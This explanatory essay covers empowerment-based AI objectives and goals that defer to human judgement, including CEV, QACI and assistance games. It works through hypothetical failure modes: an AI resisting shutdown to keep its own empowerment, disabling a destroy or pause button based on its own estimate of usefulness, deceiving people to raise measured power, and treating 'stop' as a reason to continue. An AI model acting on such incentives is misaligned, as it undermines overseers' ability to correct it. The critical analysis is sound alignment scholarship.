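Empowerment measures how much difference an agent's choices can make, whatever the agent wants, so unlike reward, it doesn't need a designer to decide what should score highly. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. They suggested that a drive for more control could help living things survive without detailed knowledge of the world. A bacterium in a sugary spot lives longer and can reach more places, and a person with more money has more options.

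### Measuring control in bits

Klyubin and his colleagues borrowed the idea of channel capacity from the theory of communication, where it means the most information that a line can carry. In their version, the line runs from an agent's actions to what happens afterwards:

$$E = \max_{p(a)} \sum_{a,\,s'} p(a)\,p(s' \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid a)}{p(s')}$$

Here p(a) is how often the agent takes action a, p(s′ | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, and p(s′) is the overall probability of that state. The maximum is over every way the agent could mix its actions.

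Suppose an agent has k actions, and each leads for certain to a different outcome. The best mix takes every action equally often, so each outcome has an overall probability of 1/k. The fraction inside the logarithm is then k, and the empowerment is log₂ k bits. A person who can walk through any of eight doors into eight different rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, or 0 bits if all the doors lead to the same room. Empowerment is lower when actions are unreliable. Two buttons with two different effects give 1 bit, but this falls to 0.53 bits if each button has the other's effect one time in ten.

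The 2005 definition of empowerment measured the agent's effect on its own later observations, and Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) still describes it that way. This version fails the test of reference to the world. An agent typing into a program that repeats every line has a lot of control over what it sees, even though nothing else changes. An agent with a body can get a similar result by moving in front of a mirror. Many later researchers instead measure the agent's effect on states of the world, which removes this shortcut but makes the score depend on the agent's model of those states.

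### The AI's power or people's power?

An AI could maximize its own empowerment or people's. In small simulated worlds, agents that seek their own empowerment move to the centre of mazes, use keys, block lava and escape from predators. Seeking empowerment helps an agent learn useful skills before anyone gives it a task.

Empowerment would be a terrible final goal for a powerful system. Turner and colleagues argued that most goals give a system some reason to gain power, but here power is the whole goal. The system would have a strong reason to prevent shutdown, because its empowerment would be 0 bits once it was switched off. It would also have no reason to leave people any control that it could take for itself.

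The engineer Jacob Cannell proposes the other version in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). He claims that a safe AI only has to empower people and doesn't need a detailed model of human values. His argument has four steps.

1. Whatever people want in the distant future, they will need things like health, knowledge, wealth and influence to get it.
2. The further ahead they plan, the more closely the best plans for different goals resemble the best plan for gaining power.
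3. An AI that maximizes people's power will therefore do roughly what they would want over the long run, even if it doesn't know what they want.
4. A capable AI has to model itself and other agents anyway, so calculating people's power instead of its own is a fairly small change to its design.

Cannell also gives a formal version. Let V score states by a person's true values, let P score them by the person's power, and let β be the discount factor. He claims that, for a wide class of values, the plan that maximizes the discounted sum of P approaches the plan that maximizes the discounted sum of V as β approaches 1. If so, power is an unusually robust proxy, because plans for many different goals converge on it. He adds that corrigibility is useful only if the system starts with the wrong goal.

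### Would the AI let people spend their power?

The convergence holds while people are gaining power, but not when they want to use it. Suppose a woman invests 100 units of money at 5 per cent a year and plans to build a theatre in 40 years, when she will have about 704. An AI that maximizes her wealth and one that shares her goal of building the theatre give the same advice for those 40 years. Then the second AI helps her build it, while the first advises her to keep the money.

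Steven Byrnes makes this objection in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022). An AI that wanted people to be as powerful as possible would not want them to trade power for friendship, beauty or fun, and would prefer that they had no desire to. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Cannell's essay, compares maximizing empowerment to rivers that all reach the same ocean. A kind person, a sadist and a paperclip maximizer would each end up wanting only power, so the AI would have removed everything that made their aims different.

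Cannell replies that the AI could maximize people's power at a set date, such as 2048, and be indifferent to how they used it afterwards. Byrnes accepts that this avoids the problem of spending. But until then, the AI would still have a reason to turn people into whatever kind of person would hold the most power in 2048. Cannell would prevent this by using a conservative definition of the people the AI has to empower, so that they remain recognizably themselves. He would also have the AI learn people's short-term values and how they weigh the present against the future, which is why his title includes "almost".

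These additions are sensible, but they weaken the original claim, because the AI now needs an account of what people enjoy, how patient they should be, and which changes would make them somebody else. A commenter compares Cannell's mistake to Schmidhuber's. Music is compressible, but a system that maximized compression progress wouldn't make music. Likewise, friendship and social status give people power, but there may be far more effective ways to do that.

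One commenter suggests that the AI could force a person to sit at a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to settle the fate of the universe. If the person can press any of a million buttons, and each produces a different universe, they have about 20 bits of empowerment from a single press. But they don't know what any button does, so they can't use the buttons to get what they want. Channel capacity measures how much the outcome depends on a person's action, not whether the person can choose an outcome.

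People also give up options on purpose, as when a tourist boards a submarine or a protester asks to be tied to a tree. Cannell answers that such people often exchange one kind of power for another, since the tourist comes home with knowledge and a story to tell. Another commenter imagines someone who decides to die after 500 years of a full life. Cannell thinks even a perfectly aligned AI would prevent suicide, because the AI could relieve the suffering that usually causes it. That is a good answer for treatable illness, but it applies poorly to a settled decision like this one. An AI that maximized power would also oppose much smaller sacrifices that nobody regards as a symptom of illness.

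### Assistants that empower their users

Researchers have built small assistants on this principle. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues trained a copilot for Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player must land a spacecraft gently. They estimated the player's empowerment from how widely the final states varied when the player acted at random, and added this estimate to the game's ordinary reward. With a suitable weight on empowerment, the copilot steadied the craft and made it easier to land. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, since a craft in the air can go to more places than one on the ground.

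Cannell attributes the hovering to a badly chosen setting and a very short game. If fuel were limited and the pilot had years of work to do after landing, a safe landing would give the pilot more power than hovering until the fuel ran out. This is right about the lander, but it means the assistant's behavior depends heavily on the length of the horizon. A commenter points out that a short horizon leads to hovering, and that with a long one the assistant never lets its user spend money.

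Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues used a simpler measure, the number of states that a person can reach. Their assistant opened a door for a second agent and moved out of its way, without knowing what that agent was trying to do. With a shorter horizon, the assistant blocked the agent's path to keep it out of a tunnel where the agent would have fewer options. An assistant can thus restrict someone now because it calculates that they would otherwise have less freedom later.

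Channel capacity takes too much computation to calculate exactly in large worlds, so Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) approximated it with contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell related pairs of examples from unrelated ones. Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated the empowerment of language-model agents, but as a measure of the agents' power, not as a goal for them.

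### What happens to bystanders

Most of this work involves one assistant and one user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander. The researchers generated 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid containing walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and bystander walk towards their own goals. In each layout, the researchers trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment over a whole episode with its empowerment when the assistant acted at random. They measured empowerment as the information that actions carry about states three steps later under fixed behaviour, without searching for the mix of actions that maximizes this information.

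The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment, with 100 layouts in each row.

| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximizes the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

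The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows, where the assistant is more capable. For the last row, Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that knows the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and stops them. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so the assistant gains less from freezing it. If they are right, empowerment's better result comes partly from this simplification, and a more accurate model of the bystander could remove the advantage.

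Some of the harm came from obstruction. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In other layouts, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never moved it because freeing the bystander didn't help the user. An assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved it. Some of the cases in the table are therefore failures to help, which many people would judge less harshly than interference.

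Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander's losses exceed its gains. Suppose the trained assistant takes harmful actions 20 more times than the random one, each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.3 units, and the bystander's gains from everything else total at most 4. The losses are at least 6, so the bystander is worse off overall. The theorem is close to simple arithmetic, but it explains why the same layout can be harmless under one objective and harmful under another.

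An obvious remedy is to maximize the sum of the two people's empowerment. The researchers tried this on a separate set of 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's success in reaching goals. Someone therefore has to decide how much weight to give each person's empowerment, since this can't be derived from the mathematics of channel capacity.

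### Power as the ability to reach goals

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham replace channel capacity with a measure of what people can actually achieve. They build this measure in stages and use axioms to narrow down the formula at each one. They take inspiration from the economist Amartya Sen, who judged how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be.

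A goal g is a set of states in which a person would have what they want. The person's capability to reach it is 1 if it is already true. Otherwise it is the expected capability at the next step, discounted by a factor γ:

$$C_g(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right]$$

The expectation uses a model of how a person with that goal would behave, including their mistakes. This handles the encrypting box because a person who wants a particular universe doesn't know which of the million buttons to press, so their capability to get it is about one in a million. The axioms for this stage allow more than one formula, and Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest.

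A person's power then combines their capabilities over all the goals they might have:

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

The axioms determine more of the formula here. The sum comes mainly from an independence condition that a goal the person can reach equally well in two situations doesn't affect which situation gives them more power. The exponent ζ comes from a condition that delaying every goal equally must not change the ranking. A preference for reliable options makes ζ greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. The logarithm comes from the requirement that power in unrelated parts of life adds up. Someone with 4 certain options in one part and 8 in another has 32 combinations, and log₂ 32 = log₂ 4 + log₂ 8 = 2 + 3.

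If a person can choose between two certain outcomes, the formula gives a power of 1 bit. If they can choose between two coin tosses with four different possible results in total, each goal has a capability of 1/2, and with ζ = 2 their power is log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. If a coin decides between two outcomes whatever they do, their power is −1 bit.

The next formula combines the power of different people:

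$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

I_h is the power of person h, and ξ sets how strongly the formula protects people with little power. The formula follows from axioms that include two ethical commitments. The first is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement as long as it doesn't reverse their positions, and the second is that adding an all-powerful person to the group makes no difference. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each have a combined score of 2 bits. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the score is about 0.91, although their total is still 6. If each has 1 bit, no gain to one can make up for taking the other's only bit.

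The last stage covers time and risk. It adds up a penalty D for low power at each future step, and then averages over the ways the future might go:

$$D = \sum_{k \ge 0} \frac{\gamma_r^{k}}{2^{\eta P_k}}, \qquad L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[D^{\rho}\right]$$

P_k is the combined score k steps from now, γ_r is the system's discount factor, η penalizes uneven power over time, and ρ penalizes uncertainty. With η = 1 and hardly any discounting, two periods at 2 bits score higher than one at 1 bit and one at 3. The axioms allow other formulas at this stage, including one that adds up the scores over time. Heitzig and Potham choose theirs because they want steady power and little risk. The axioms narrow the choice considerably, but ethical judgements remain, some of them in the settings γ, γ_r, ζ, ξ, η and ρ.

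The system maximizes L only softly, in case the formula has missed something important.

### Menus, confirmations and norms

An AI that maximized channel capacity would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's system takes account of the fact that people choose badly from long menus. If β measures how reliably a person picks the option they want, the best number of options is about

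$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

For β = 2 and ζ = 2, this gives about 6.4.

| Options offered | Chance of getting the one the person wants | Power by Heitzig and Potham's measure | Channel capacity for a perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.6 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.3 bits |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 bits | 6.6 bits |

The measure handles long menus more sensibly, but with six options the person still picks the wrong one 40 per cent of the time. Someone who only wanted one of the first two options would be better off with the short menu. The system can't account for this because it is designed not to form beliefs about what a particular person wants.

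The system would also sometimes ask people to confirm an order. Suppose a person chooses between two actions, makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time, and values a result one step later at 99 per cent of its value now. If the system obeys at once, the person's capability to get the action they want is 0.891. If it asks for confirmation once, obeying when the answers match and starting again when they differ, the capability rises to 0.964. The system would not ask twice, because the delay and the extra chances for error would outweigh the added safety and lower the capability to 0.958.

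The system has reason to make binding commitments and follow social norms, since people can plan better when they can predict what it will do. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham tested an earlier version in a small grid world where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go. This is encouraging, but an experiment with only one person tests hardly any of the formulas for combining different people's power, and the grid was tiny.

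### The pause button and the destroy button

Heitzig and Potham also consider a system that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each working button gives people an extra choice, which is worth 1 bit. But while the system is paused, people lose the power that its help gives them, and if they destroy it, they lose that power for good. For most settings, the system keeps the pause button working and disables the destroy button.

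In the paper's numerical example, a person has 100 bits with the system's help and 90 without it. The system leaves the pause button on as long as the chance that the person will pause it at each step is below about 1 in 11. By the paper's approximation, the system leaves the destroy button on only if the chance of its use is far smaller. With a 5 per cent chance of pausing, that chance would have to be below about 1 in 1,000 per step.

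This falls well short of corrigibility as Soares and colleagues define it, since their second requirement is that the agent has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button. The shortfall also grows with the system's abilities. By the same approximation, if the system's help were worth 100 bits instead of 10, it would disable the pause button as soon as the chance of a pause exceeded about 1 in 100. Because the calculation relies on the system's own estimate of how much it helps, a system that overestimated its usefulness tenfold would disable the button when people most needed it. The example also assumes a fixed probability that someone presses the button, and doesn't treat a press as evidence that the system is doing harm.

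Heitzig and Potham openly discuss several other incentives that could be worrying:

- The system might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if accurate beliefs would lead them to cooperate less and achieve less.
- It might gain more power than the people it helps. For example, it could do research and share all its findings, but perhaps only the system could understand some of them.
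- It might take power from some people to give it to others, or reduce people's power now to increase it later.
- A training process might produce a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, in which people seem to have more power than they do.

Heitzig and Potham point out that the system would do the things in the first three items only when this increased people's combined power as the formula measures it, so it isn't clear that anyone should object. This defence works only if the formula is right. Someone deceived to improve coordination has lost something that a count of achievable goals doesn't include. They suggest a penalty for leaving people with mistaken beliefs about one another, but this would be an extra term that their axioms don't imply.

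### Are options what people value?

Empowerment fits considered judgements better than compression progress does. Freedom is on Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, and hardly anyone wants to be helpless. A system that aims to preserve people's options also has good reason to avoid killing them or doing irreversible damage, which is a large advantage over a system that maximizes pleasure.

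But counting options doesn't measure their value. Suppose a prisoner can type any text of 1,000 letters on a keyboard. There are 26¹⁰⁰⁰ such texts, so this choice gives about 4,700 bits. If a free person can choose among eight towns, eight jobs and eight partners, these choices give only 9 bits. Channel capacity counts every text as a separate outcome. Heitzig and Potham's measure does the same if each text is a separate goal, and allowing for a typing mistake in one letter in a thousand reduces the total by only about 3 bits. A powerful system could raise either score enormously by giving everyone a keyboard and a permanent record of what they typed, while reducing their other choices to almost nothing.

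Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the measure, because some kinds of goal come in many more variations than others. They suggest deriving the list from statistical data on what people want, or treating every state in the system's model as a goal. The second option doesn't solve the keyboard problem, because the number of states depends on how finely the model describes text and how coarsely it describes towns. Replacing the model can also change how much power everyone counts as having. Using data on human goals is more promising, but a list that gave little weight to meaningless texts and a lot to choosing a home would contain much of what people know about value, just as Looks's weights on kinds of data would have to.

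Heitzig and Potham also mention a compromise in which the system starts with no idea of what people want, learns about their goals, and gives more weight to the ones they are likely to have. This would make the system more useful to someone who wants to use up some of their power to reach a goal, because that goal would count for more than one nobody has. It would also bring back the difficulties of learning human values that Heitzig and Potham hoped to avoid.

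### Could developers train it?

Developers can estimate empowerment over a few steps in a small grid, but nobody can calculate it for a person's whole future. The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, and most of the powerful ones are useless because nobody can find them. In Cannell's example, some short string of characters would transfer billions of dollars in cryptocurrency to anyone who typed it. A naive calculation would count everyone with a keyboard as able to get that money. A better measure has to predict what people could work out, so its accuracy depends on a model of human abilities as well as a model of the world.

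Checking what a trained system has learned would be harder still. An AI that wants to empower people and one that wants to empower itself both first need resources and knowledge of their own. Cannell accepts that the two would behave alike for a long time, and that people could hardly tell them apart by what they said or did. He suggests studying their internal workings and testing them in realistic simulations. Unless such tests succeed, training may reward the selfish AI as much as the helpful one, just as CoinRun rewarded going to the far right as much as reaching the coin.

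Byrnes adds that the outcome depends on the exact training signal, which Cannell doesn't provide. In a comment on Cannell's essay, he asks how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. People understand empowerment well enough in everyday cases, but they have no clear way to extend the idea to very unusual ones. He therefore recommends that researchers write an exact formula and give the system many worked examples. Heitzig and Potham have now supplied such a formula, although their algorithms have been tried only on very small problems.

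### Who counts as a person?

The system also needs a list of whose power counts. Cannell would let it recognize agents broadly, which might include animals, uploaded minds and groups. That protects more beings, but a company or a swarm of software agents would then have a claim on the system's help, as a child would. A narrower list leaves everyone else in the position of the bystander in the grid.

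The choice matters a great deal in Heitzig and Potham's formula because the formula strongly protects the weakest people. With ξ = 1, a person with 0 bits has as much influence on the combined score as about a thousand people who each have 1,024 certain options. Adding one severely disabled patient to the list could redirect most of the system's efforts. Some people would welcome that, and others would think it went much too far.

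If the size of the population can change, each extra person adds a positive term to the formula's sum, which lowers the combined score unless that person is infinitely powerful. One person with a single yes-or-no choice scores 1 bit, while a thousand people who each have 1,024 certain options together score about 0.03 bits. A system that could influence the birth rate would therefore have a reason to reduce it. The formula also violates the power version of Thomas's Dominance Addition, because the score can fall when everyone gains a little power and new people with plenty of options are added. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in large applications, and their examples keep the group fixed.

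Each death causes a large loss if the dead stay on the list with 0 bits. But if the system can take people off the list, removing the weakest is one of the easiest ways to raise the score. Byrnes describes a human version of this in his comment, where somebody distressed by another person's helplessness can help them, avoid thinking about them, or stop regarding them as someone who matters. The system would have the same three options unless people wrote the list and kept it out of the system's control.

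## How do goals that defer to human judgement fare?

Heitzig and Potham's system tries to help people without learning what they want, whereas goals that defer to human judgement make learning this the whole task. Such a goal describes a process that would find out what is good, such as a long reflection or a question to a particular person, and scores outcomes or actions by the result. The goal can be short even if human values are complex, because it relies on the values people already have instead of listing them. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes the best-known version as predicting what idealized people would want, instead of programming in what designers think people want.

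### What people would want on reflection

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would ask for that if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful AI should start by acting on the volition of all humanity, extrapolated in four ways.

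| Change to the person | Example |
|---|---|
| They know more | Fred learns where the diamond is and asks for box B |
| They think faster | After a week's extra thought, someone drops an elaborate plan for getting a banana and uses a simple one |
| They are more the person they wish they were | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he also wants to be free of hatred, and without it the idea would horrify him |
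| They have grown up further together | People argue with and influence one another for years instead of deciding alone |

Three things make an extrapolation of a person's wishes less trustworthy. "Spread" is unpredictability. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if they had one but would complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

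The wishes of billions of people also have to cohere, which depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity can outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. The system also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now follow, that is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

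None of this has been put into mathematics yet. Suppose we score a preference by multiplying the percentage of people who hold it by its strength. If the 60 per cent have a strength of 1 and the 10 per cent have a strength of 8, the minority wins by 80 to 60. At a strength of 5, the minority would lose. The result depends on how strength is measured, but Yudkowsky gives no scale for comparing it between people and no rule for discounting muddle or distance. He calls his three measures ad hoc, and he describes the procedure that turns a description of Fred's brain into Fred's volition only as "something complicated".

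He meant the process only as a starting point. It would mainly work out what program humanity wants to run, which might be a completely different procedure. He changed his mind about part of the design within two days of writing it, because strict rules about agreement could make it too hard to replace the programmers' first choices.

### Would the wishes converge?

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random pattern in a mathematical game will eventually die out. These wants have little in common, and it isn't obvious that more knowledge and thought would make them more alike.

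Yudkowsky expects some agreement for two reasons. Many disagreements rest on factual mistakes that people would correct if they knew more. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, as with Catholics and Protestants in Belfast who hated each other, while the wishes of people who love everyone, as Gandhi did, reinforce one another. The system may not need much agreement if it only provides emergency help, since even a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of a solar system wouldn't want it turned into paperclips.

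This is convincing for preventing disasters, which nearly everybody has reason to oppose. It is much weaker for questions that thoughtful people still dispute after years of argument, such as how to compare populations. Yudkowsky also admits that convergence could be bad. If 80 per cent of people were selfish on reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He refuses to prevent this with a built-in bill of rights, because he expects he would get at least three rights in ten wrong.

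If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. This is a good way to fail, provided the system can recognize when this happens. The programmers could then try another definition, but Yudkowsky would allow them only about three attempts, so that they couldn't keep trying until they got an answer they liked. Different definitions could also lead to different stable answers. He would accept any that makes a good world, which is reasonable for avoiding catastrophe but means giving up on a single correct answer.

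### Finding one conversation in the universe

Tamsin Leake, who co-founded Orthogonal, has tried to turn this idea into an exact formula called QACI, for "question-answer counterfactual interval". It extrapolates one person or a small group instead of all humanity. Leake and Persson give the mathematics in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*. The formula works roughly as follows.

1. **A real exchange.** A computer generates a huge random file, called the question, and sends it to the user. The user thinks for a day, say, and sends back an answer. Only then does the AI start.
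2. **Find the world.** The formula considers all universes that a certain kind of computer could simulate. It picks out those that contain the question and two large records of the AI's surroundings, one made before the question and one after.
3. **Find the question.** In each universe, the formula looks for a pair of programs that can take the question out of the world and put another file of the same length in its place. Simpler and faster programs get more weight.
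4. **Change the question.** The formula replaces the random file with a request such as "return a good scoring of actions". It then follows that universe forward and looks for the answer the user would have sent.
5. **Score the actions.** The answer is itself a piece of mathematics that gives each possible action a score between 0 and 1.

The formula then combines the answers. In simplified form, with plain averaging, the result is

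$$\text{Score}(a) = \sum_h w(h)\,u_h(a)$$

Here h is a hypothesis about which universe this is, where the question is, and what the answer would be. The hypothesis has weight w(h), and u_h(a) is the score of action a under that hypothesis's answer. The AI outputs one action that it expects to score highly.

A day is too short to work out what is good, but the user can answer by asking the formula to run the exchange again with a new question containing their notes. A thousand such rounds would give the user almost three years of thought, although none of those days would actually happen.

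In an earlier version, the answer scored whole worlds. Orthogonal switched to scoring actions so that a weaker AI could produce something modest, such as written advice on reducing the danger from AI. Leake and Persson also saw no sign that scoring worlds would make the right answer easier for the AI to guess.

The project is unfinished. Leake announced the group in *Orthogonal* in 2023 and expected significant progress within months to years. The published formula leaves some definitions open, including how to combine the scores from different hypotheses. Leake worked on a second version that would find the user through the computer running the AI, but now thinks another approach, ESP, has superseded it. ESP appears to be the subject of *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, where a commenter asks how much damage a user could do by making a fundamental mistake that isn't obvious.

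### Whose answer does the formula find?

The formula has to pick out the intended user's answer, not something that merely looks like it. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* expected the extracting programs to return garbage in the vast majority of worlds, and hoped the few correct answers would outweigh the noise.

The later version counts an answer only if it carries the right tag, a string of about two billion bits calculated from the answer and the question together, so random data will practically never match. The tag is also deliberately slow to calculate, so an extracting program that made up an answer and tagged it would lose most of its weight. The formula favours the matching file that is closest in time, which makes it harder for an attacker to plant a copy later.

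But anyone who can read the question can calculate the tag, so a correct tag doesn't prove that the intended person wrote the answer. A powerful AI elsewhere might simulate the exchange with an imitation user whose answers suit its purposes. Suppose the real user rates a helpful action 0.9 and a harmful one 0.2, while the imitation rates them 0 and 1. The helpful action scores higher overall only if the imitation has less than about 41 per cent of the weight. An imitation with far less weight could still change which action scores higher when the real user rates the two almost equally.

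Even the right person may give a bad answer. Critics cite Mao Zedong and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried as examples, and doubt that anyone's values would survive being handed control of the future. Leake replies that the process needs only one reasonable person or small group who wants everyone's values to count, and that this person can use the extra time to design a safer process. That helps, but a long deliberation can also introduce errors. If each round has a 0.1 per cent chance of an error that goes undetected in later rounds, a thousand rounds have a 63 per cent chance of at least one such error. Comparing separate runs could reveal some of these errors, though all the runs would share the same person's blind spots.

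### Why write the goal entirely in mathematics?

Orthogonal wants to avoid the ontological crises that de Blanc described. A goal about diamonds or happy people can lose its meaning when the AI's model of the world changes, but a mathematical definition keeps its meaning. QACI also refers only to files, because Orthogonal thinks a long, unique string of bits is much easier to identify under any physics than a diamond. The group wants a goal that would lead to good actions if a system with unlimited computing power pursued it, so that a real AI would only have to make good enough guesses about that goal.

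Readers of Orthogonal's plan raised several objections. One was that moral judgement depends on fuzzy recognition that nobody can compress into a simple formula. This is a good objection to a formula that lists what is good, but QACI leaves the recognition to the user. Another was that every part of an AI's understanding could drift, even its foundations of mathematics, so people have to keep correcting it instead of solving the problem once. That objection is stronger, because a fixed formula doesn't guarantee that the AI will keep reading it correctly, and QACI offers no remedy if the AI misreads it.

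A third reader wanted a method that solves easier problems first and becomes more powerful gradually. Scoring actions partly allows this, since a weak AI could give advice. But even a weak AI would have to make sensible guesses about a formula that covers whole universes.

### Learning what someone wants from what they do

An assistance game has two players, a person and a machine, who try to maximize the same reward. Only the person knows what the reward is. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues set out the idea in 2016. The machine gives each possible reward R a probability and updates it as the person acts:

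$$P(R \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid R)\,P(R)$$

Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and then sees the owner warm a teapot. If people who want tea do this 80 per cent of the time and people who want coffee do it 10 per cent of the time, the probability of tea rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05), or 89 per cent. The owner also has a reason to warm the teapot early, because the robot can then help sooner.

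The figures of 80 and 10 per cent are assumptions about how people turn wants into actions. Many methods assume that people usually choose what is best for them and sometimes make random mistakes. If the robot assumed that its owner tends to do the opposite of what they want, the same teapot would be evidence that the owner wants coffee.

Could the robot learn which assumption is right by watching for longer? Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved in 2018 that it could not. They divide a person into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. For someone who always chooses cake over salad, two possible explanations are

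$$\text{choose the highest reward:}\quad R(\text{cake}) = 1,\; R(\text{salad}) = 0$$

$$\text{choose the lowest reward:}\quad R(\text{cake}) = -1,\; R(\text{salad}) = 0$$

Both lines predict cake every time, so watching the person can't distinguish them. But a robot that believes the first will serve cake, and one that believes the second will serve salad. The person might also take cake out of habit, without wanting anything, or want salad but give in to temptation, as many dieters would say they do.

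Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. That doesn't work here. The two lines are almost equally simple, because the second only reverses the planner and the sign of the reward. The explanation by habit is also never much longer than the correct one. A short program can take the correct planner p and reward R, work out the resulting behaviour π, and output "always do π, want nothing". Therefore

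$$K(\text{always } \pi,\, 0) \;\le\; K(p, R) + c$$

where K is the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation and c is a small constant.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the correct explanation is much longer than the simplest one, because it has to describe exactly how people go wrong. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A correct planner would have to include the size of this effect for chocolate and for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the result about reversed rewards doesn't depend on it.

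People do work out what others want, and often agree about it. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions. They hope that a few of these, with enough data, will be sufficient to infer what people want. For example, designers could tell the robot to believe people who calmly say they regret a choice. The robot couldn't have learned this rule from behaviour alone, because a statement of regret is itself behaviour, and a reversed planner can explain it too.

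A language model is trained on many human judgements about other people's mistakes, so it could learn to judge mistakes in a similar way. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but treating those judgements as the standard is a normative assumption, and cultures differ in how they explain the same behaviour. The theorem therefore rules out learning values from behaviour and simplicity alone, but not value learning in general.

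Coherent extrapolated volition needs such assumptions too, because it has to treat Fred's hatred as a flaw and his wish to be rid of it as part of his values. QACI mostly avoids the problem by using an answer that someone wrote for the purpose.

In PreDCA, a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy that helped to inspire QACI, the AI searches its model of the universe for the agents that existed before it, works out which of them are its users, infers their goal and helps them achieve it. It must not mistake a nearby fly or the process of evolution for a user. Leake designed QACI to locate files instead because it seemed hard to predict whether PreDCA would capture the right part of a user's mind.

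### Applying the tests

These goals fit considered judgements better than compression progress, reward or empowerment do, because they aim at the judgements people would reach after reflection. But the more reflection a goal includes, the harder it is to compute. Asking Fred what he wants today is easy and gets him box A. Predicting what all of humanity would want after centuries of growing up together fits much better, but nobody can calculate it. Computing the exact QACI score would require simulating entire universes from their beginnings.

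A system can still make useful guesses about what people would want, just as a friend can guess that Fred would prefer box B without simulating his brain. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to something on reflection. But such a guess is a proxy for human judgement, so making the goal computable this way brings back part of the problem that deference was supposed to solve.

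QACI does well on reference to the world. The exchange took place before the AI started, so the AI can't raise its score by manipulating the user. But as with Hibbard's use of people's earlier values, the user's values go out of date, unless the user answers by deferring to people who live later. Coherent extrapolated volition and assistance games lose this protection if the system keeps consulting people it can influence.

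QACI passes the problem of robustness from the designers to the user. The AI will search for the action that scores highest under the user's answer, so the user has to write a scoring rule that is safe to maximize. The user has far more time than the designers did, but the rule may still have an unforeseen maximum. Yudkowsky's version is more cautious, because he expects humanity to want a good enough solution to its emergencies rather than the best possible future.

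Both goals do badly on accepting correction. Before the final launch, Yudkowsky would let programmers stop the system but not steer it, perhaps through a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. After launch, the system would obey people's extrapolated wishes even when living people objected. Orthogonal also wants an AI whose actions remain good once humans no longer control it. Leake points out that the user's answer could favour building a correctable assistant, but the formula does not require this.

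In an assistance game, as in the off-switch game, the machine accepts correction only while it is unsure what the person wants and has a good model of how people make mistakes. If it thinks people do the opposite of what they want, it will treat "stop" as a reason to continue.

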